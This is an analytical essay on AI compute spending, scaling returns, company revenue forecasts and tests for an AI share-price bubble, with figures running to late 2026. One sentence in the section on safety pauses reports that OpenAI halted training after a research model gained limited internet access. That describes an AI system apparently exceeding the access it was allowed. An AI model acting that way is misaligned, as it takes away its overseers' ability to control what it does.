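OpenAI kept its loss figures private while they were flat and published them about nine months after they began to fall steeply. This timing is consistent with a company protecting its reputation. Pachocki explains it differently, saying that publishing helps competitors but the industry now urgently needs shared safety measures. OpenAI may also have wanted to keep rivals from learning which approach had stalled.

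The decision to keep spending is easier to defend than the secrecy. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 two months before the reports of diminishing returns, so it already had another way to improve its models. Compute contracts can't explain the decision, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed most of their large ones later.

### DeepSeek and the Jevons paradox

The next shock came from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose V3 model seemed to need surprisingly little compute. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, or 2.79 million chip-hours at $2 each, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of what Anthropic had told investors in 2023 that its next frontier model would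 need.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on V3 that roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors apparently reasoned that if a good model needed so few chips, Nvidia's customers had ordered too many.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft answered within a day: "Jevons paradox strikes again!" The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal because they made coal worth using for more purposes. If a new AI method cuts compute per task to a tenth, total demand for compute rises only when customers run more than ten times as many tasks.

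In an essay that month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued instead that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the existing trend, and that developers spend such savings on training smarter models because those models are worth so much. His argument requires the better model to earn more than it costs, but it doesn't require customers to run ten times as many tasks.

The hyperscalers didn't cut back. Within two weeks of the crash, Alphabet announced plans to spend $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion. They ended up spending $91 billion and $132 billion. Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion in July 2025.

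Customers' behaviour has mostly supported Nadella's argument, and is better evidence than higher spending by the companies that made it. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, large companies are spending far more than a year ago even though revenue per token has probably fallen. Some of that increase must come from better models, so it can't all be attributed to lower prices.

Past spending doesn't seem to have driven the response to DeepSeek. But Nadella was predicting how customers would react, because he had no time to measure it. Neither he nor Amodei said how much use would have to grow, or what a better model would have to earn, to justify the chips already on order. Without such a figure, they could easily have kept making the same argument if demand had disappointed.

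### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and warned that it wouldn't lead the benchmarks. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and Altman said OpenAI didn't have enough chips to offer the model more widely. A month earlier, executives had defended their spending by arguing that cheap models would increase demand for chips, and GPT-4.5, though expensive, was also increasing it.

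Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. The 2020 formula predicts that this increase would cut loss by 11%, but GPT-4.5's loss was only about 4% lower. The formula described general text, though, while OpenAI's test uses the company's own code, so the gap isn't clear proof that the model fell short of its scaling curve. The capability scores are stronger evidence of a shortfall. GPT-4.5 scored 137, less than o1, which had a higher loss but additional training in reasoning.

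OpenAI acted on the disappointing result. In April it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July, because the newer GPT-4.1 was as good or better for many purposes and far cheaper. A company making the sunk-cost error might have kept selling GPT-4.5 to recover the cost of training it, but OpenAI freed the chips for models that customers wanted more. It didn't apply the same scepticism to its plans for data centres.

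Altman introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 by comparing it to an expert with a doctorate. Many users were disappointed, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers who preferred it. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so its reception couldn't show what a larger training run would achieve. The model was also better than its reputation. On Epoch AI's capability scale, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 by as much as frontier models improve in an average year, and OpenAI released it less than six months after GPT-4.5, although o3 had already made part of that gain.

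A week after the launch, Altman told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI but that OpenAI would still spend trillions of dollars on data centres. He said the company had better models that it couldn't offer because it lacked the capacity. By early November, OpenAI had announced deals with Oracle, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft and Amazon, and Altman put its total commitments at about $1.4 trillion.

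These were new promises, so no earlier contract forced OpenAI to make them. They were also many times larger than everything it had spent up to then, so they were unlikely to be an attempt to rescue past investments. OpenAI may have wanted to protect its reputation, since hesitating after a poor launch would have looked like doubt. But Altman also had information that the public lacked. In July an unreleased OpenAI model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and progress over the following year suggests that he was right to be confident about the technology. OpenAI's revenue shortfall in autumn 2026 is still a reason to doubt that customers would pay enough for $1.4 trillion of capacity.

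### Microsoft's cancelled leases

Microsoft is the best example of a company that cut back. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. In March they reported that it had also dropped about 2 gigawatts of planned projects in the United States and Europe over six months. The analysts thought Microsoft had more capacity coming than it expected to need, and that it had decided not to support further OpenAI training. In April Microsoft confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including a $1 billion project in Ohio.

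Microsoft said it "may strategically pace or adjust" construction in some areas, but it kept its $80 billion spending plan for the year. Nadella had explained part of his thinking on a podcast in February, when he said he expected the industry to overbuild and looked forward to leasing capacity cheaply in 2027 and 2028.

Microsoft left projects where it could do so cheaply and continued those where most of the cost was still worth paying, as a company that pays attention to its forecasts should. But the cuts only partly reflected its judgment of AI, since OpenAI took its training work elsewhere and other companies leased some of the space. TD Cowen said these companies included Google and Meta.

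The forecast was too low. By the autumn Microsoft was short of capacity, and it signed contracts with smaller cloud companies, including one with Nebius for at least $17.4 billion and another with IREN for $9.7 billion. Over the next nine months, its leases that hadn't yet begun more than doubled.

Microsoft, the one large company that reduced its plans, soon had to buy capacity from others, and other executives could draw the dangerous lesson that they should not cut theirs. Investors who sold railway shares in the 1830s similarly seemed to have lost their nerve. Microsoft's decision may still have been reasonable given what it knew, and one forecast that was too low is little evidence about whether the next will be too high. Even so, an executive who proposes a cut in 2027 will probably have Microsoft's 2025 leases cited against them.

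### Faster progress in 2026

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared steady trends with faster-growing ones on four measures of AI capabilities and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, driven by reasoning models. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks, according to Anthropic. A year later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

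Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Pretraining has improved too. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025 and 0.225 in November 2026, the last for an unreleased model. Loss fell about 1.7 times as fast in the second period as in the first. This change is much smaller than the sevenfold one at OpenAI, but Anthropic measured it on different text, so an oddity in OpenAI's test can't explain it.

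AI progress is weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark trend is real, but an investor who used it to forecast how much work AI could do for customers would be far too optimistic.

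Progress can also speed up while returns to spending diminish. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, on one way of splitting the data, Anthropic's capability score rose by 15.5 points a year before its Opus 4.5 model and by 28.8 points a year after it, or 1.9 times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. If spending rose fourfold while the annual gain rose 1.9-fold, each point cost about twice as much as before. This isn't an estimate of Anthropic's return on investment, because a point may have become more valuable and much of the money paid for serving customers.

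In June 2026 Anthropic considered what would happen if returns to scale diminished and progress stalled. It thought this unlikely because every capability it could measure had followed the same trend, and wrote, "We have not yet seen that curve bend." That was a fair summary of the evidence, but Anthropic didn't say how far the curve would have to bend for the company to buy less compute.

### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

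In a December 2026 essay, Jared Kaplan argued that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, according to 机器之心. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

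Kaplan's figures make it less likely that model size explains most of the year's progress. When Anthropic's scores jumped in spring 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered whether the company had increased its training compute by an unusual amount, since its Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as earlier ones. Mythos may still have been much larger than its predecessors.

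A run of 10^26 operations would cost Anthropic roughly $370 million. This assumes that a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, so the run takes about 69 million chip-hours, and that each hour costs $5.30, the rate Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion on compute every quarter, so even ten such runs in a year would make up less than a tenth of its annual compute spending.

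The simplest investment case, that each new model needs a training run ten times as large, therefore can't justify most of the compute Anthropic buys. The cost of training also protects Anthropic from competitors less than its 2023 pitch deck implied, because a rival that learned the same methods could afford a run costing a few hundred million dollars.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Labs find better algorithms by trying ideas, and a lab that tests 1,000 ideas at 1% of the size of a full run uses as much compute as ten full runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that small tests aren't always enough, because some methods barely help a small model but help a large one a great deal. In his invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations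 and four times as efficient at 10^25, so a lab that tested only at the smaller size might discard it.

Reinforcement learning and generating artificial training text also use compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, around $5 billion of it on research and development, and that the final training runs of its released models made up a minority of that $5 billion. AI systems now do some of the research, which uses still more compute. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times as fast.

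Customers use much of the AI computing capacity that doesn't go to research and training. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's total for research, training and running models for customers combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier labs as a group don't use most of the world's capacity. A slowdown in training would matter much less to data centre owners than a slowdown in customer use.

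Kaplan's essay implies that firms can still justify spending on compute, but that they need different evidence to do so. No public curve comparable to the scaling laws for training shows how progress depends on compute for experiments. If a lab doubled its experiments and found only 20% more useful improvements, outsiders would see nothing unusual in its training runs.

Kaplan's disclosure that his company's best models needed so little compute to train is fairly credible, because the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute and gains little by revealing this. The same commitment gives it an obvious interest in his other claim, that compute remains essential, so that claim deserves less trust.

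### OpenAI's changing totals

Much of the apparent swing in OpenAI's total for future compute spending, from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion and then back up, comes from comparing different periods and different kinds of spending. The averages below assume that spending is spread evenly over each period, and the last three figures cover the five years from 2026 to 2030.

| Total, $bn | When OpenAI gave it | Period | What it covers | Average per year, $bn |
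|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | November 2025 | Eight years | Commitments for about 30 gigawatts | 175 |
| About 600 | February 2026 | To 2030 | Compute | 120 |
| About 750 | July 2026 | To 2030 | Compute | 150 |
| About 856 | July 2026 | To 2030 | Compute and infrastructure | 171 |

Average annual spending fell by only 31%, although the February total was 57% lower. Even 31% may overstate the cut, because the $1.4 trillion probably included higher annual spending after 2030. OpenAI could also lower the total without breaking many contracts, since some of the original commitments were only letters of intent.

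Stan notes that OpenAI presented the $600 billion to investors as a more moderate figure. Five months later, a presentation for a computing deal gave a figure of about $856 billion. The two figures may cover different categories of spending, so some of the 43% increase could come from a change of definition.

The press first reported the $750 billion figure on July 22, in the same month as the presentation, so it isn't a later reduction from $856 billion. Hess (2026) wrote in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that some people worried the investments were too large. A second report on September 9 repeated the figure and added that OpenAI still felt very short of compute, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*. The *Financial Times* revealed the $856 billion figure nine days later. Spending on OpenAI's own sites may explain part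 of the gap between the two figures. On the day of the first report, OpenAI announced a data centre in Georgia that could cost more than $30 billion, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元，斥资300亿美元建数据中心*.

OpenAI raised its spending forecasts while its customers wanted more capacity than it had, so the increases alone are weak evidence of escalation. But it has less room to cut spending than it did in February. Its signed contracts total about $730 billion, close to its forecast, although the two figures aren't directly comparable. Amazon's $138 billion contract runs for eight years, and OpenAI hasn't published a timetable for the $250 billion it promised Microsoft. If weak revenue now leads OpenAI to lower its forecast, it may have to renegotiate contracts. That situation would test its willingness to change course much better than the forecast increases do.

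### Pausing for safety

Compute commitments could also discourage a company from slowing down for safety, because it has to keep paying while its most advanced training is paused. They haven't prevented short pauses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company wouldn't slow down by itself and wanted the whole industry to act together. Yet on November 30 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (research on making models behave as intended). Anthropic spends roughly $4.6 billion on compute in six weeks, but a delay doesn't waste most of that, because the company can use the chips to serve customers or run safety experiments. Dean and Larsen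 (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a longer slowdown that also shifts compute to other uses. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, while 51% serves customers. Contracts would be a small obstacle to such a plan as long as customers wanted the extra capacity. They would matter more in a pause of many months, since the company might need better models to earn the money it owed, and more still if demand was already weak.

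## How well forecasts of AI progress, spending and revenue have done

Since 2022, AI companies, analysts and sceptics have made enough forecasts with specific dates to compare with what happened. Some predict how good models will become, others how much companies will spend on data centres or how much customers will pay. A good record on one of these is little evidence of accuracy on the others. For example, someone in 1847 could have correctly predicted heavy spending on British railways and still lost money on the shares.

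### Progress

The best-known optimistic forecast, Aschenbrenner's suggestion that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, isn't due yet. *Situational Awareness* also explained where the improvement would come from, including 2027 training runs, the largest of which would use 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26, less than five times GPT-4's total. At Anthropic, at least, fast progress has needed much smaller training runs than Aschenbrenner expected.

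In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether power, chips, data or delays inside the hardware would stop training runs from growing. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030 if compute kept growing about fourfold a year. On that path, the largest run would have used about 5 × 10^26 operations in mid-2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. The largest run would use more than 3 × 10^27 by the end of 2026, and most Claude models are far below that. Epoch AI's forecast could still be right, because it covered only what labs could do, whether or not they chose to pay for it.

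Shukla (2025) makes the most precise prediction of a plateau, in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*. Shukla drew an S-shaped curve relating training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The curve is anchored to two models, trained with about 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and levels off near 95%. Shukla concluded that each further tenfold increase in compute would add only one or two percentage points. The paper's detailed figures are gains of 12 points at 10^25 operations, 3 at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27.

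Shukla took the curve's exponent, 0.34, from Hoffmann and colleagues and applied it to compute, but they had fitted it to model size. Used this way, it cuts the removable loss by 54% for each tenfold increase in compute, while their 2022 formula implies about 30%. That error would tend to make the curve flatten too early. The choice of test matters even more, because MMLU-Pro has a ceiling of 100%, and Shukla could be right about it even if AI improved enormously at everything else. In 2026 progress sped up on several broader measures. Shukla did better in predicting that further gains would come from new methods, post-training and longer reasoning rather than scale alone. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress largely agrees with this narrower claim.

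| Who | When | Prediction | Result by December 2026 | What the forecaster stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | March 2022 | Deep learning was "hitting a wall" | Wrong; GPT-4 came out a year later | An audience, and support for rival methods |
| Marcus | March 2024 | By the end of the year, seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, price wars and no massive advance | Broadly right, except that o1 reasoned much better | The same |
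| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Not due; progress fast, training runs smaller than expected | Clients for his investment firm |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | Runs of 2 × 10^29 operations feasible by 2030 | Not due | Grants and paid research |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2024 | Gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued | Right about OpenAI until early 2026, when loss began falling fast | Funding for a lab with a different approach |
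| Shukla | December 2025 | One or two points per tenfold compute | Plausible for one test, misleading about AI in general | Interest in other kinds of AI |

### Spending

Analysts have underestimated capital spending for three years in a row. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that their average forecast at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% both times. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts spending at $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Growth of 20% would have produced about $185 billion in 2024 and $289 billion in 2025, so actual spending was 30% and 44% higher.

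Analysts' consensus forecast for capital spending in 2026 was $465 billion in autumn 2025 and $527 billion that December. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports that it then rose by $127 billion in a single earnings season, to $667 billion, which implies that it was about $540 billion when the season began. Vanguard's figure for 2026 is $777 billion, 44% above that $540 billion, although the year isn't over and the two sources may count different firms. Some of the error came from higher memory chip prices, which analysts could hardly have foreseen in full.

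Analysts have repeatedly expected the boom to slow down soon. In December 2025 they forecast that annual spending growth would fall from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026, but in the third quarter of 2026 it was 84% at the four largest companies. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that analysts' estimate of Alphabet's 2027 spending has risen from $82 billion to $301 billion. Vanguard's consensus forecast still shows a slowdown, with spending of $1.1 trillion in 2027 and almost no growth from then until 2030. TrendForce is more bullish, and Telecompaper reported that it had raised its 2027 growth forecast. The increase added about $96 billion to TrendForce's total for nine companies.

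The companies' own forecasts were also too low, but by less. Fitzgerald notes that in October 2024 Amazon expected to spend $75 billion that year. It spent $83.9 billion, 12% more, although less than three months remained when it made the forecast. In February 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) put the four largest companies' plans for the year at more than $300 billion, and they spent about $360 billion. Their 2026 plans rose by roughly 14% between January and October. Companies should forecast this spending better than outsiders, since they decide how much to spend, and analysts who rely on company guidance repeat its errors.

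In June 2024, Aschenbrenner guessed that the world would invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that implies about $765 billion, so his guess was about a third too low. The analysts' consensus of January 2026, a year and a half later, was only slightly closer. The comparison is rough because he counted AI investment worldwide, while the analysts counted all capital spending by a few firms.

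| Who | When | Prediction | Result | What the forecaster stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus | January 2024 | Growth of about 20% in 2024 | 56% | Clients; little penalty for errors that colleagues share |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | About $500bn of AI investment in 2026 | About $765bn on Goldman's model | Clients for his investment firm |
| Analysts' consensus | January 2025 | Growth of about 20% in 2025 | 73% | As above |
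| Four largest companies | February 2025 | Over $300bn in 2025 | About $360bn | Investors' approval |
| Analysts' consensus | January 2026 | About $540bn in 2026 | About $777bn, partly estimated | As above |
| TrendForce | October 2026 | Growth of 60% in 2027 | Not due | Sales of research to the electronics industry |

### Revenue

While raising money in September 2024, OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025, according to Isaac and Griffith (2024) in *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year*. OpenAI later raised the forecast to $12.7 billion, as Quartz reported, and then to $13 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI eyes $13B in revenue this year, $174B by 2030*. TechSpot reported actual revenue of $13.07 billion, 13% above the original forecast.

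Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that OpenAI expected revenue of $29.4 billion in 2026. Annualised figures leaked since then suggest it will take in roughly $35 billion. The targets OpenAI missed in late 2026 were therefore ones it had raised since that forecast. Its most recent forecast, of $70 billion in annualised revenue by the end of December, looks like its least accurate, even though it covered only about three months.

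OpenAI was much less accurate about its cash burn. In September 2025 The Information reported that the company expected to burn about $17 billion in 2026. The latest projection is $45 billion. Revenue for the whole year will probably exceed the early forecast, so lower-than-expected sales late in the year can't explain most of the $28 billion difference.

Anthropic's forecasts were much too low. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the figure at $81 billion in November, three to four times the target. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Anthropic later told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July. The result was over $65 billion. In December 2025 Dario Amodei told Fortune (2026) that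 Anthropic passing OpenAI's revenue within a year was "maybe even the most likely world". It did so in the second quarter, at least by each company's own accounting.

| Who | When | Prediction | Result | What the forecaster stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | On trend, OpenAI at $10bn annualised by late 2024 or early 2025 | Reached in June 2025 | Clients for his investment firm |
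| OpenAI | September 2024 | $11.6bn in 2025 | $13.07bn | A higher valuation |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $29.4bn in 2026 | Roughly $35bn, estimated | A higher valuation |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | $20–26bn annualised by the end of 2026 | $81bn by November | A higher valuation, or an easy target to beat |
| Amodei | December 2025 | Anthropic could well pass OpenAI within a year | It did | Customers and investors |
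| Anthropic | By June 2026 | Over $50bn annualised by the end of July | Over $65bn | A successful share sale |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | $70bn or more annualised by the end of December | About $50bn at the end of November | A new funding round and a listing |

Most of these forecasts were too low, even though companies have a reason to exaggerate when they are raising money. Both labs repeatedly raise money from the same investors, so they also benefit from setting targets they can beat. Missing a target makes it harder to raise money. Forlini reports that OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after cutting the amount and the valuation it was seeking.

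### Cahn's $600 billion question and Goldman's doubts

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked in September 2023 who would pay for the chips that Nvidia was then selling at a rate of about $50 billion a year. He doubled that figure to cover the other costs of a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. A year's worth of chips would therefore have to bring in $200 billion over their lifetime. In June 2024 he repeated the calculation with chip sales of $150 billion and got $600 billion. He thought revenue was about $500 billion short of that.

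Wang and Chen report that Nvidia's data-centre sales reached $75.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026. By Cahn's method, a year of sales at that rate would require $1.2 trillion in revenue. In June 2024 the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was less than 1% of the amount required. It is now $131 billion, or about 11%. If the chips last six years, the $1.2 trillion can be spread over that time at $200 billion a year, which no longer seems implausible compared with the two labs' revenue. But revenue also has to cover the chips bought in earlier years, and companies are still buying more.

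Cahn made a bolder claim in 2025, arguing in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that only artificial general intelligence (AGI) could justify the data centres being proposed, some plans for which had reached 250 gigawatts. He wrote that the probability of AGI implied by the spending was diverging from the probability implied by scientists' beliefs, because model progress had "tapered off". He was wrong about model progress, which was speeding up. The spending may also imply less about AGI than he supposed, because a company can build just to keep up with its rivals. It is still unclear whether anything short of AGI could pay for 250 gigawatts. Cahn's firm, Sequoia, helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026, according to The Next Web.

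The other famous challenge was a Goldman Sachs report from June 2024, *Gen AI: too much spend, too little benefit?* In it, Jim Covello, the bank's head of equity research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve and doubted that its costs would fall far enough to make automation pay. He guessed that investors' enthusiasm might fade if important uses didn't emerge within 12 to 18 months. By the end of that period, companies were paying billions for coding tools and investors were more enthusiastic than before. Covello had also warned that bubbles can take a long time to burst, and his advice to keep shares in the companies that supply AI infrastructure did well.

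In the same report, the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted only a small effect on productivity over ten years. Wachter and Wachter cite his 2024 estimate of about 0.7 percentage points. Working backwards from the spending, their own model implies 5 to 58 points of extra GDP growth by 2030. It is too early to check either estimate against the outcome.

Views within Goldman differed. Its 2024 report also contained optimistic forecasts, and two weeks later its strategist Ryan Hammond described investors' growing worry about AI spending, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Goldman Strategists Say Big Tech’s AI Splurge Worries Investors* (2024). In December 2025 Hammond's team argued that spending in 2026 could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion. That would have brought it to $727 billion, which was close to the outcome. Goldman Sachs now estimates that companies will invest about $7.6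 trillion in AI from 2026 to 2031. Even if that forecast is correct, Covello's doubts could still be justified, because it estimates how much companies will need to spend, not what they will earn.

### Profit

It is too early to check the main profit forecasts. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected to start generating cash in 2029 or 2030, with revenue of about $200 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow about 55% a year to reach that level in 2030 from roughly $35 billion in 2026.

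Friar also said in November 2025 that OpenAI could break even if it wanted to. That is hard to believe for 2025 as a whole, given TechSpot's figures. OpenAI lost about $21 billion that year and spent $19.2 billion on research and development, so it would have lost nearly $2 billion even without that spending.

Anthropic has published enough to show how much depends on the definition. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives these results for the first half of 2026:

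| Measure | Result, $bn |
|---|---|
| Net profit | −80.7 |
| Operating profit | −0.7 |
| Operating profit without share-based pay and non-cash donations | +1.6 |
| Cash from operations | +3.9 |

Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, is an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. The same kind of charge made up $34 billion of its $42 billion loss in 2025, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. A forecaster who predicted that Anthropic would be profitable in early 2026 would be right on two of these measures and wrong on the other two. None of the four shows whether the data centres will pay for themselves over their lifetime.

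### What a good record is worth

Sceptics have been most clearly wrong about AI's capabilities and about how soon customers would find uses for it. Their doubts about profit are mostly untested. Insiders predicted spending better than outsiders did, but they were no better at predicting revenue. Anthropic, despite its optimism about the technology, underestimated its own sales by a factor of three or more.

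These patterns come from a small and biased sample. People remember forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong and forget vague ones. If 80 people guessed at random whether spending would beat the consensus, about ten would be right three years in a row, and some would become famous for it. Failed companies also drop out of the record. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and Microsoft hired most of its staff less than a year later. Few people now check what Inflection told its investors, while OpenAI and Anthropic attract attention because they grew.

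Revising a forecast partway through the year also biases the record, because the forecaster already knows part of the result. OpenAI's $13 billion forecast for 2025 was almost exact, but the company made it during 2025. The forecasts aren't independent either. Analysts who underestimated spending in 2024, 2025 and 2026 may have made the same mistake each year, by assuming that growth would soon return to normal. When growth eventually does, a forecaster who has learned to add 40% to the consensus will be badly wrong.

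A correct forecast of spending doesn't show that the spending will pay off. Spending rises when executives and investors believe it will pay off, so a forecast of spending is partly a forecast of their beliefs. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a huge increase would have been just as accurate if the data centres had turned out to be worthless. In 1998, someone who wrongly believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days could have correctly predicted a boom in fibre. Forecasts can also help cause the spending they predict, as the chip industry's roadmaps did.

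### Tests for a bubble

Economists tried in 2026 to test directly whether AI shares were in a bubble. The usual method looks for explosive prices by fitting an equation such as

p(t) = μ + δ × p(t−1) + noise

where p(t) is the price in one period and p(t−1) the price in the period before. If δ is 1, the price wanders at random around any steady trend. If δ is above 1, departures from the trend feed on themselves. With a δ of 1.05 a month, a departure grows by about 80% in a year. Researchers repeat the test over many periods to find when explosive growth started and stopped.

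In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues show that a useful new technology can cause a standard test to detect a bubble when there isn't one. They simulated share prices that rose only because the technology temporarily raised dividend growth. The test should give false alarms 5% of the time, but it gave them in 93% to 100% of cases.

To address this, they estimated how the Nasdaq share index moved with investment in information technology, productivity and patents between 2006 and 2019, then tested for explosive growth only in the part of later prices that these measures don't explain. They found none from 2020 to 2025. On average, the index was about 17% below the level the three measures implied. The same method found a bubble from December 1999 to March 2000, though only at the weakest of the usual standards of evidence.

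In the fitted equation, 10% more technology investment raises the estimated fair value of the Nasdaq by about 23%, so a spending boom makes high share prices look more justified even if the spending is a mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their result limits the size of any bubble without ruling one out. They get the same result when they leave investment out. But they did find weak signs of explosive growth in a version with nine explanatory variables, and their data end before the huge spending of 2026.

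Volatile share prices can be mistaken for bubbles, so *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) uses a version of an older test that allows for changing volatility. The older test found bubbles at some point since 2022 in 11 of 12 large technology and chip companies, and the new version found them in six. It found bubbles still under way in Alphabet and the chipmakers TSMC and Micron when the data ended in early 2026, but none in the Nasdaq as a whole.

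But the test doesn't compare prices with earnings. Sarkar and Wells link Alphabet's rise partly to stronger results at Google Cloud, which would be a good reason for the shares to rise. When Chen and colleagues adjusted Alphabet's price for revenue and research spending, the sign of a bubble disappeared.

A bubble can end in this statistical sense without a crash. Sarkar and Wells date the end of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024 in one part of the paper and August in another. Nvidia was worth about $4.5 trillion in March 2026, so anyone who sold its shares then would have missed a large gain. The method also allows for only one bubble per company, so it couldn't have found a second one at Nvidia.

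Wang and Chen compare methods of testing for a bubble without running any, and conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They would judge chipmakers, cloud companies, model developers and start-ups separately, because some have large profits and others depend on hopes for the distant future. Tests of share prices can't cover OpenAI, which isn't listed, or show whether a data centre will repay its cost. They propose judging repayment by checking whether a company's AI revenue covers a year's wear on its equipment, its running costs and a normal return on the money invested. Many companies don't report their AI revenue separately, so outsiders often can't do the calculation.
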